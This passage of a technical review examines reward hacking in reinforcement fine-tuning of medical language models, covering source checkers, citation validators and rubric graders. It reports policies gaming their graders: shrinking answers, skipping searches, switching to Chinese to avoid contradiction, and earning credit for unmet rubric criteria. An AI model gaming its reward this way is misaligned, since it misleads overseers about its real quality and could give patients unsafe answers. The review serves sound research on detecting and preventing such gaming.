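| 31 October 2026 | Existing evaluations become read-only |
| 30 November 2026 | Shutdown of the evaluation service, including its graders |
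| 6 January 2027 | No new fine-tuning jobs for the remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | Shutdown of GPT-4.1 |

The fine-tuning dates, not the November date, apply to graders inside fine-tuning jobs. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the October date matters more than the January deadline because the guide lists only o4-mini. Checking whether the third grader really improved clinical accuracy will require a different model, most likely an open one.

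### What penalties for named behaviours can prevent

A penalty works well when a program can check the unwanted behaviour completely. For example, a strict format check can reject any response with even one word before the thinking section, however it is worded. A limit on answer length is just as easy to enforce and would probably have stopped most of the padding with aspirin and heparin.

Early answers are harder to detect. Developers want to know whether the reasoning led to the answer letter, but the program can check only whether the text resembles phrases on a list. The policy can avoid those phrases, as it did in Med-RLVR. A longer list or a heavier penalty would catch more cases but also punish more legitimate responses. For example, Bin Tarek and Beheshti's list includes "We can conclude the answer is", which could also end a sound argument. Blocking one shortcut can also make the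 next one more rewarding, as happens with graders that check medical sources.

None of these penalties applies to false reasoning that is correctly formatted. In its sixth stage, Med-RLVR again answered the question about the man with chest pain and asthma. It wrote two short sentences in the right place and chose clopidogrel. The first sentence gave his ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps) of 58 per cent as a reason for an antiplatelet drug, but that value is normal and is no reason to prescribe one. The response has the right letter, no preamble, no repetition and probably no listed phrase, so it would earn full marks under every reward described here except those that grade free text. A grader would have to check the medical claim itself to mark the response down.

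## Graders that check claims against medical sources

A source checker can catch false medical claims that an answer key misses. The usual method splits the answer into separate claims and compares each with a passage from the medical literature or a patient's record. In this standard task, called natural language inference (NLI), a model decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

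Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared four such checkers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that could search a medical library, request a check of a draft and then give a final answer. The library held PubMed abstracts, clinical reference articles and textbooks. If the agent answered without using up its allowance of checks, the system ran one automatically. The training set had 1,513 health and biomedical questions. The four checkers were interchangeable parts of the same reward:

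- The log-probability checker splits the answer into sentences and labels each with Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the labels.
- The classifier also works on sentences but uses PubMedBERT, a much smaller model that Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on clinical examples of the three labels.
- The hybrid uses GPT-4o-mini to extract the claims and Meditron to label them.
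- The GPT-4o-mini checker uses that model for both jobs, with a prompt that discourages neutral labels.

### Why the reward favours short answers

The reward multiplies a base score by a term that depends on the checker:

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \alpha\,\phi) + P_{\text{format}}, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of claims and $p_k$ is the checker's confidence in its label for claim $k$. The value $s_k$ is +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and -1.5 for a contradicted one. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 in the main experiments. The format term subtracts 0.5 if the answer lacks its markers and 0.3 if it has fewer than 50 characters.

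Suppose three answers have the same base score of 0.5, no format penalty, and a checker that is fully confident in every label.

| Claims in the answer | Checker score $\phi$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 supported | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 supported, 1 neutral | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 supported, 1 contradicted | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The last answer contains twice as much supported information as the first but receives little more than half the reward. It would need a base score of 0.86 to receive the same reward.

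Averaging over claims favours short answers only when some claims are more likely to be contradicted than others. If every claim had the same risk of contradiction, the expected value of $\phi$ would be the same for one claim as for ten. When the risks differ, the policy can raise the average by dropping all but the claims least likely to be contradicted. $\phi$ doesn't penalise leaving out a warning, because the checker examines only what the answer contains.

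The base score does little to prevent this. Exact match with the reference answer makes up 58 per cent of it, but the references usually exceed 500 characters, so a free-text answer will hardly ever match one exactly. Word overlap makes up 25 per cent, and a length score that reaches its maximum at 80 characters makes up the other 17 per cent. An answer with a word-overlap score of 0.2, about average in these experiments, therefore gets 0.05 from overlap and 0.17 from length.

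Ji and colleagues multiply the two parts so that strong support cannot make up for a wrong answer. The length score weakens that safeguard because a completely wrong answer of 80 characters still has a base score of 0.17, which full support would double to 0.33. That is higher than the 0.22 that an answer with average word overlap and only neutral claims would earn.

*GLoC-EHR* (2026), which presents a model that reasons over patient records, reports a similar preference for brevity. The evidence the model lists is meant to be sufficient to predict the outcome, but using sufficiency as a reward favoured shorter lists. The paper uses it as a separate training loss instead.

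### A checker that labelled almost everything neutral

The log-probability checker labelled 97 to 99 per cent of claims neutral, whatever the evidence. This kept $\phi$ close to 0 for every answer, so the checker had almost no influence on training. A distilled version of the same Meditron model had nevertheless reached 81.2 per cent accuracy on an NLI test.

Ji and colleagues traced the failure to three causes by fixing them one at a time. First, the system cut retrieved text to 256 tokens, which left the checker with one or two sentences. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of supported claims from 0 to 35.7 per cent. Second, the system split answers into sentences, but one sentence can contain several claims and a passage may support only some of them. Using GPT-4o-mini to separate the claims raised the share slightly, to 37.5 per cent. Third, the log-probability scoring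 was biased towards the neutral label. Replacing it with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the share to between 65.6 and 77.5 per cent.

Accuracy on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will behave in training. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a newer medical search agent, uses an NLI model with 89.3 per cent accuracy on a medical validation set and a 512-token limit on evidence. Neither figure measures how often the model gives each label to the policy's own answers, the distribution that Ji and colleagues recommend monitoring.

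The policy trained with the log-probability checker still improved. Its BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare an answer with a physician's reference, rose from 0.538 before training to 0.599. GPT-4o-mini later classified 80.1 per cent of its claims as supported. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to the automatic checks, which led the policy to put its answers between the required markers. It did so in 98.9 per cent of cases, against 58.6 per cent for a policy trained only to search.

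### Short answers, no searches, then Chinese

The GPT-4o-mini checker gave a much stronger signal, and the policy learned a series of shortcuts. Ji and colleagues added a countermeasure after each one.

| Training set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini checker alone | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters |
| Format penalty added | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples made no search |
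| Bonus of 0.1 for searching added | 96.6% searched, but length fell back to 141 characters |
| Limits on searches, checks and turns added | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to respond in English added | No more Chinese answers |

One test question was whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. The policy trained without countermeasures replied in one sentence that eating them may not cause it, but that the person should avoid doing so. The checker found one claim in this reply and labelled it supported, although the reply didn't explain why the risk is low.

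When a policy stops searching, it answers from memory. This probably helped the policy because the checker then had no retrieved text that could contradict the answer. Switching to Chinese worked in a similar way. The checker's prompt was written for English, and Ji and colleagues think the checker was less likely to mark Chinese answers as contradicted. A Chinese answer would share few words with an English reference, but because of the base score, a typical answer would lose only around 0.05 for this.

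In a single run without countermeasures, the same shortcuts appeared in the same order as in the table. The checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers became shorter at about step 60, searches dropped at about step 110, and other languages appeared at about step 140. Each countermeasure therefore probably blocked one shortcut and left the others available, rather than causing the next one. It would be safer to look for all the shortcuts before the first full run, for instance by manually scoring a one-sentence answer, an answer without a search and a translated answer.

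With all the countermeasures in place, BERTScore was 0.601 and the checker used in training labeled every claim as supported, but neither result shows that the answers were clinically better.

### Does a moderate checker beat a strong one?

Ji and colleagues conclude that training with a moderate signal produces better answers than training with a strong one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with the classifier had a BERTScore of 0.600 and a support rate of 54.0 per cent, compared with 0.591 and 86.1 per cent for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini. Each result comes from a single training run with one random seed, and they describe the 0.009 gap in BERTScore as within plausible noise. They nevertheless treat the order of the two checkers as robust.

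Results from other base models make that hard to accept. The table gives BERTScores, and it includes both scores where the study reports two different ones for the same combination.

| Checker | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.599 | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| Classifier | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| Hybrid | 0.565 | 0.542 / 0.555 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.582 / 0.565 | 0.437 |

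The classifier beats GPT-4o-mini on all three models. But the log-probability checker, which gave almost no signal on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, scores best on two models and is 0.001 behind the best score on the third. On Llama, the classifier also loses clearly to the hybrid, although the hybrid's support rate was much higher (72.0 against 49.4 per cent). If the classifier succeeded because of its moderate strength, we would expect it to beat both the log-probability checker and the hybrid.

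Changing the weight $\alpha$ reverses the order of the classifier and GPT-4o-mini on Qwen2.5-7B. At 0.5, the classifier scored 0.531 and GPT-4o-mini 0.547. At 2.0, they scored 0.545 and 0.584. Ji and colleagues predicted that the classifier would be stable across weights and that GPT-4o-mini would get steadily worse as the weight rose, but neither prediction held.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. When Ji and colleagues kept the automatic checks but set $\alpha$ to 0, BERTScore was 0.576. A checker that labels everything neutral gives nearly the same reward, but the run with that checker scored 0.599. Although the two runs differed in other ways, such as the limits on searching, a difference of 0.023 between such similar rewards makes a difference of 0.009 look very small.

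The compared policies also differed in training length, not only in their checkers. Most runs lasted 150 to 200 steps, while the GPT-4o-mini run without countermeasures lasted 377. The policy that scored 0.591 averaged 0.94 searches per question, so it can't be the version that had stopped searching. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how much damage the shortcuts did.

The evidence for the classifier is stronger on other measures. Its policy had more word overlap with the references (0.215 against 0.184) and scored 58.3 per cent on MIRAGE, a set of medical exam and research questions, against 52.1 per cent for the GPT-4o-mini policy. The classifier is also cheap and runs locally, and it may well be the better choice for Qwen2.5-7B at the default weight. But it remains unproven that its moderate signal explains the advantage.

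A checker's signal strength can also vary with the model being trained. On Qwen3-4B, the same classifier gave a support rate of 85.3 per cent, which Ji and colleagues would class as strong. The policy did not go through the full sequence of shortcuts, and nearly all its answers kept the required format. Ji and colleagues suggest that a smaller model can find fewer shortcuts. Alternatively, a high support rate may sometimes just mean that the policy writes well-supported answers.

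The support rates are difficult to interpret because Ji and colleagues treat the 54.0 per cent as the classifier's own verdicts in one place and say in another that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rates. If the classifier produced the 54.0 per cent, the gap between it and 86.1 per cent may reflect different judges as well as different policies. If GPT-4o-mini produced it, the policy trained with the classifier wrote answers that were less well supported than those of the policy trained with almost no signal, which scored 80.1 per cent. The policy trained with the classifier also made no searches on a separate set of 85 questions, so a moderate signal did not always prevent search avoidance.

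### A fixed number of diagnoses

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that removes some of these shortcuts. The models read an intensive-care patient's record and gave five ranked heart diagnoses, each with its reasoning. The format check requires exactly five diagnoses, so a model can't improve its score by listing only the safest one. The patient's record is already in the prompt, so the model can't avoid the evidence by not searching for it.

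The reward adds three parts:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + 2\,\tilde{r}_{\text{grounding}}$$

The correctness part of the reward is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match the patient's recorded diagnoses. For grounding, an NLI model compares the reasoning with each section of the record separately. Each section's score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. The reward uses only the score with the largest magnitude, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Checking sections separately avoids the truncation that contributed to the neutral labels in the study by Ji and colleagues. But if one section scores +0.9 and another scores -0.8, the contradiction in the second section has no effect on the reward.

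Adding the parts also lets well-supported reasoning make up for a wrong diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning earns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, the same as a correct diagnosis with neutral reasoning (1 + 1 + 1 = 3) and more than a correct diagnosis with fully contradicted reasoning (1 + 1 + 0 = 2).

Accuracy also improved. On 1,000 held-out cases, Llama-3.2-3B's F1 score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported rose from 31.8 to 61.6 per cent. The Gemma models gained less, about 3 points of F1. Most of Llama's accuracy gain came from the correctness reward, and its F1 reached 57.5 without the grounding term. Adding that term lowered F1 by 3 points and raised average grounding from 0.56 to 0.77.

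Tamo and colleagues re-scored the answers with a second NLI model that wasn't used in training. The share of correct, supported diagnoses still rose on all five models, by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 points under the training checker. Tamo and colleagues attribute the difference to the second model's lack of biomedical training. It could also mean that the policy learned some patterns that only the training checker rewards. The re-check makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from reward hacking, but it doesn't show how much of it does.

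Tamo and colleagues use the term "grounded errors" for wrong diagnoses with supported reasoning. Their published rates imply that these fell from about 34 to 24 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B's diagnoses after training. Other errors fell much faster, so grounded errors grew from about 60 to 80 per cent of all wrong diagnoses. Even when the trained model's diagnosis is wrong, a doctor who reads its reasoning will usually find support for it in the record. Tamo and colleagues warn that such reasoning may look authoritative. Their reward also treats the retrieved evidence as correct, so an outdated guideline could support an outdated treatment.

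### Rewarding references that exist

A simpler check asks only whether a cited reference exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to any evaluator that doesn't look it up. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a program that looks references up in two scholarly indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex. The reward is

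$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $N$ is the number of references, $|S|$ the number of sentences and $k$ the number of sentences without a citation. An answer with no references gets -1.

On 40 medical questions with four answers each, the share of fabricated references fell from 85.5 to 76.7 per cent, which was still higher than the 68.5 per cent from an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The 76.7 per cent figure is probably a little optimistic because it comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, which Goyal identified on the same 40 questions.

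Goyal checked the model for signs of gaming in six ways. Four of the checks found no increase in references reused across questions, duplicates, mismatched citation numbers or sentences stuffed with citations. The other two covered how many references the high-scoring answers contained and where in the range of scores the improvement occurred. Goyal concludes that the gain is genuine, which seems fair as far as whether the references exist.

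The reward still has an obvious weakness, because citing references raises the score only when more than about a third of them are real. The trained policy averaged -1.31, so it would have scored higher by citing nothing. It apparently didn't learn to omit references, perhaps because it almost never sampled an answer without them. A longer run or a different prompt could lead it to do so.

The share of references with a DOI, the code that links directly to a publication, also fell from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, since the model had often invented these codes. Leaving out the DOI also removes the detail that a reader could check most easily.

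A real reference can still be irrelevant. For a question about cannabidiol and liver enzymes, the trained model cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward for this question fell, so it isn't a clear case of reward hacking, but the program would accept any of those papers it could find. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a stricter reward for research assistants. This reward checks that each citation leads to a retrieved passage, then uses a language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.

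### True claims that don't answer the question

Even a supported claim with a real reference may be irrelevant to the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured the effect outside medicine. Rewarding only factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5 per cent of comparisons with the base model's. Adding a reward for detail increased precision further but lowered the win rate to 36.9 per cent, because the model added true but general statements. Combining precision with a reward for relevance instead raised precision by 23.1 points and the win rate to 54.4 per cent.

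A relevance term must have enough weight in the reward to discourage irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward in which the relevance term contributed little, and found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that wrote at length, about two-fifths of the long answers contained such claims.

*G-CARL* (2026) applies the idea to explaining medical reports to patients. A checker judges whether each claim is relevant to the patient's report and whether the retrieved evidence supports it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a comparable test of necessity and correctness to rubric rewards. Neither of G-CARL's checks detects omissions. A reply to the man with crushing chest pain could contain only relevant, supported claims about heart attacks and never tell him to call an ambulance.

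## Graders that credit criteria the answer does not meet

A rubric can catch an omission that a source checker misses. If the rubric for a question from a man with chest pain includes the criterion "tells him to call emergency services now", a reply without that advice should lose the points. But this works only if the grader detects the omission. Inexpensive graders often don't, and training then rewards answers that come close to a criterion without meeting it.

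Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran the main study of this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO twice, changing only the grader. Each run made five passes over 12,519 medical prompts with RubricHub rubrics.

To choose the two graders, the researchers had several models mark the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical prompts and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 82.9 per cent of criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1 per cent, nearly as often as GPT-5 (92.6 per cent). Qwen3-30B-A3B, another cheap grader, agreed on only 61.9 per cent, and nearly all its errors were credits for criteria the answer did not meet.

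### The exploitation rate

To separate real improvement from grader mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria the training grader has just started to credit, and count how many the reference judges reject.

They do this every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader credits it now but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three reference judges reject it. The exploitation rate is

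$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

with the sums running over all criteria of all the test prompts.

Suppose the only test prompt is the one about chest pain. At the previous checkpoint, the grader credited the policy's answer only with explaining why a heart attack must be ruled out. At the current checkpoint, it credits four more criteria. It counts the new answer's advice to see a doctor "if the pain persists" as telling the man to call emergency services.

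| Newly credited criterion | Weight | Reference judges who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call emergency services now | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Says what to do while waiting | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Recommends follow-up | 2 | none |
| Gives lifestyle advice | 1 | none |

The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50 per cent. The explanation about heart attacks doesn't count because it isn't newly credited. The advice on what to do while waiting counts as a valid credit, although two of the three judges reject it. With a majority vote, the rate would be 70 per cent.

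This is why Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. The bound holds as long as it is rare for all three judges to reject a criterion that the answer meets.

### Training under a weak and a strong grader

The exploitation rate on medical prompts rose from 39 to 65 per cent under the weak grader but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent under the strong grader, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The reference judges gave the larger policies higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

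The starting rate of 39 per cent is compatible with GPT-4o-mini wrongly crediting only 10.3 per cent of criteria before training, because the 10.3 per cent is a share of all verdicts, most of which denied credit. The reference judges credited the untrained policy with roughly 29 per cent of the rubric weight, so about a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave were probably wrong from the start. The same rough calculation gives 16 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, close to its exploitation rate throughout training. Training under the strong grader therefore seems to have kept the share of wrong credits about constant, while training under the weak grader roughly doubled it.

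The measure could exaggerate this rise. Once the policy has properly learned to meet a criterion, the grader tends to keep crediting it, so it no longer counts as newly credited. The criteria newly credited at later checkpoints may therefore include more borderline ones, whose verdicts change from one answer to the next. However, the rewards in the weak-grader run also diverged. The reward calculated from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising. A signal based on the policy's own word probabilities also peaked mid-run.

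Mahmoud and colleagues then tested both medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25 per cent of its gain, but their scores imply a loss of about 19 per cent. The policy trained with the strong grader was already ahead of it by step 100 and kept nearly all of its gain.

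The weak-grader policy still scored well above the untrained model after the decline, so this run would not count as reward hacking on HealthBench under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But from step 200 onwards, the proxy reward rose while the HealthBench score fell, so a developer relying on GPT-4o-mini's reward would have kept training.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their medical runs and two parallel runs on science questions in which the grader credited a criterion the answer did not meet. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the grader's explanation and the three judges' objections, then wrote a sentence explaining the grader's error. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three main types.

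The sentences contain no medical content by design, so the examples below pair real criteria with invented answers. The criteria come from a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rubric.

| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | Answer that a lenient grader might credit |
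|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion for the whole | 36.0% | The injury is much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It is much less common after age 5." |
| Inferring content that the answer does not state | 34.6% | Cases decline after about age 5 because of ligament and bone development | "Cases decline sharply after age 5." |
| Accepting a loose match on the topic | 29.4% | The peak is between 2 and 3 years of age | "It mostly affects young children." |

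The most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent, was crediting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The grading instructions already rule this out, so clearer instructions probably won't solve the problem. Grading each criterion in a separate prompt may not help much either. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on medical answers with expert labels, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

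The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types barely changed with the grader, the domain or the training step. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric grading, not weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but the three types are so broad that almost any mistaken credit involves a missing part, an inference or a loose match, so we would expect a fairly similar mix from most graders.

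A wrongly credited criterion also doesn't always mean that the answer is medically flawed. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses each of two synonyms for the injury. A grader that accepts "loose ligaments" makes an error under this rubric, but the answer is just as useful to a parent. The exploitation rate therefore measures departures from the rubric's wording, some of which matter much more than others.

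### Can we trust the reference judges?

The main objection to these results is that the reference judges are language models too. Each agrees with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, but this could be because they are accurate or because they were trained similarly. They match medical experts' labels about as well as physicians match each other's, though the experts labelled answers from older models, not from the trained policies.

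Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a judge would shift its scores by a constant amount, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise. But a bias that depends on writing style could. In the weak-grader medical run, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. If the reference judges often miss content in long answers, they would reject more criteria as training went on, even when the answers met them.

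GPT-4.1, a fourth judge, also makes mistakes when grading HealthBench answers. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), it checked 500 unaltered answers for several kinds of error. It reported a failure to seek information in about 45 per cent of them and each of the other errors in less than 2 per cent. Some of those answers may have needed a follow-up question, but GPT-4.1 sometimes marked a criterion as met when its own reasoning indicated that it was not. A judge with good average accuracy can still perform very poorly on particular criteria.

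Yang and colleagues ran a second test with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, trained on RubricHub's medical prompts, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points.

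At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited 41.5 per cent of the criteria that Claude rejected, but rejected only 2.5 per cent of those that Claude credited. These disagreements are too one-sided to be random noise, so GPT-4o-mini is systematically lenient, at least by Claude's standards.

These results do not prove that the grader's errors cause the decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested causation by giving a grader a known flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench data twice, once with an ordinary rubric judge and once with 0.5 added to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the ordinary judge but fell to 36.1 with the flawed one.

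Other flaws did less damage. A bonus for certain words led to a score of 44.4, and one for phrases of blessing led to 43.2. The policy never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format. The experiment shows that a flaw in the grader can lower quality, but not how much damage natural errors do, because a bonus of 0.5 is much larger than the usual credit for one criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance differences between runs could also have affected their results. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the exploitation rate rose at all three policy sizes and in the science run with the weak grader (from 63 to 75 per cent). The exact numbers are less certain. When Yang and colleagues repeated one of their 4-billion-parameter runs, the average late-training score on HealthBench-Hard was 23.1 in one run and 26.2 in the other.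 That difference is about twice the 1.5-point decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found after step 200, although a steady decline within one run is more informative than a difference of the same size between two runs.

### Vacuous credit

Another way to test a grader is to remove the content that a criterion requires and see whether the grader still gives credit. Fan and Yoon (2026) did this in *MetaRubric* after noticing that graders often reward answers that entirely lack the required information or action, a failure they call "vacuous credit".

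In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions. It does not ask for a location or give a schedule, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

For the deletion test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited with meeting a particular criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. It removed everything that could satisfy the criterion from one, leaving the generic statements, and removed the generic statements from the other, leaving the required content.

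| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content therefore made little difference, especially to GPT-4o-mini. The figures may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.5 could have left traces of that content in some answers. They still suggest that graders often give credit for the gist of an answer rather than for the specific content a criterion requires.

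One vacuous credit can reverse a training update. Suppose three answers to a question each score 0.5. A fourth deserves 0.4 but gets 0.6 because of a vacuous credit worth 0.2. GRPO gives the fourth answer an advantage of +1.73 and the others -0.58 each, so the policy learns to write more answers like the worst one in the group. Without the vacuous credit, the fourth answer would get -1.73 and the others +0.58 each.

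MetaRubric tries to prevent this by asking the grader for three scores from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Satisfaction $u^{\text{sat}}$ measures whether the answer fulfils the requirement, coverage $u^{\text{cov}}$ whether it contains the required information or action, and support $u^{\text{sup}}$ whether the answer and the permitted evidence back this up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

$$\rho = \min\left(u^{\text{sat}},\, u^{\text{cov}},\, u^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

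In the stent example, the coverage score should be 0 because the answer never asks for the location. The credit would then be 0 even if the grader gave full marks for satisfaction. An answer that states a wrong figure would get marks for coverage but fail on satisfaction.

MetaRubric also limits the total reward if the answer makes unsupported claims, and reduces it for padding or irrelevance. A small reader model tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and its success adds to the reward. Between training stages, the system rewrites unclear criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

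The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three related algorithms (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO). PubMedQA consists of research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The HealthBench-Hard scores cover only criteria about accuracy.

| Model | PubMedQA: GRPO | PubMedQA: best related algorithm | PubMedQA: MetaRubric | HealthBench-Hard: GRPO | HealthBench-Hard: best related algorithm | HealthBench-Hard: MetaRubric |
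|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

Fan and Yoon emphasise the gains over GRPO, which range from 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA. The gains over the best related algorithm on PubMedQA are only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and 0.2 points is one question on a 500-question test. Each result also comes from one training seed.

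It is also unclear how much the three-score rule contributes. When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks from the Qwen3-4B run, the HealthBench-Hard score fell by 1.22 points. When they kept the checks but held the rubrics and weights constant, it fell by 3.17 points to 9.85, below the score for ordinary GRPO. The checks seem to help only when the rubrics can change. They could fail on their own because one grader produces all three scores, and a grader that reports a nonexistent question about location may also give credit for coverage. Repeating the deletion test with the three-score prompt would show how often this happens, but Fan and Yoon report results only for the ordinary prompt.

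### Other remedies

Using a stronger grader is the best-supported way so far to reduce wrong credits, though it can't fix a rubric that omits something important. It is also expensive, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini and a training run needs millions of verdicts.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the weak grader's mistakes harder to exploit. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a question. A habit that earns credit on one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. For Qwen3-8B, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the model's answers late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent, but the share of wrongly credited criteria fell only from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the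 first run with dropout scored 3.0 points higher than the run without it, but the repeat run showed no gain.

Splitting compound criteria into single requirements should also help, because it should prevent the most common specific error, which is crediting a criterion when the answer meets only part of it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses single-requirement criteria and has the grader choose between "correct", "missing" and "wrong", which earn 1, 0 and -1. With ordinary yes-or-no grading, a false statement and an omission both earn nothing. Changing to three verdicts raised the HealthBench-Hard score of a 4-billion-parameter policy from 32.7 to 36.4 in a single-seed comparison. Zhu and colleagues did not compare compound criteria with split ones or count how often the grader credited unmet criteria, so the gain may come from penalising false statements rather than from more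 accurate grading.

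## Rubrics that reward additions and rarely penalise errors

A policy can learn to write worse answers even when the grader applies every criterion correctly. An answer about chest pain might deserve every point it gets and still repeat itself, drift off the question and include false statements that no criterion covers. A more accurate grader can't prevent this, because the fault is in the rubric.

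### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. On 500 medical questions, the three reference judges compared the final policy's answers to the base model's, once with the rubric and once without it. In the rubric-free comparison, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions, then gave an overall score. The judges compared every pair in both orders so that a preference for whichever answer came first would cancel out.

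The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions with the rubric, but the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent without it. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the reverse happened on only 8.

| Rubric-free rating (1 to 7) | Base model | Trained model | Change |
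|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality fell less under the strong grader than under the weak one, by 0.95 points compared with 2.26.

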